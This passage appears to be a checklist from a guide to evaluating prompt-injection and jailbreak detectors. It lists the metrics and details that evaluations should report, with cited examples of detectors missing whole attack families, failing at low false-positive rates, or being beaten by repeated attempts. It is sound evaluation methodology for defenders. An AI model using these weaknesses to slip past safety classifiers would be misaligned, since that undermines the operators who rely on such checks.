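- How many attacked inputs the classifier got wrong before the attack, and whether the rates include them. Leaving them out lowered the overall rate in the worked example from 16% to 11.6%.
- How the researchers chose the threshold, and the realised FPR on separate clean inputs like those the system will receive. The thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated prompts usually exceeded their target FPR on real users' prompts.
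- The FPR on clean inputs that resemble attacks. For the detectors trained for *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, no threshold gave both an FPR of at most 10% on such inputs and an F1 score of at least 0.95. About a third of the wrongly flagged inputs had estimated attack probabilities above 90%, so a higher threshold couldn't fix the problem.
- The TPR at a low FPR as well as at the default threshold. PIGuard caught most AgentDojo attacks at its default threshold and almost none at an FPR of 1%.
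- A separate TPR for each kind of attack. When guarding Llama-3, MTK caught most jailbreaks on average but almost none from the SAA family.
- What the attacker knew, how much the attacker could change, and which attacks the testers tried. Two versions of the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues had very different success rates against the same detector.
- The number of attempts per target, the rule for combining them, and what happens after a flag. Ten attempts at 16% can mean an 83% chance of success or a 19% chance, depending on whether the first flag closes the account.
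- False alarms per task or session as well as per input. In Liu's replay of AgentDojo, ProtectAI v2 flagged under a third of clean tool outputs but blocked over two thirds of tasks.
- The number of independent inputs behind each rate, with an interval. Shaw's single success in 43 attacks left the true rate very uncertain.
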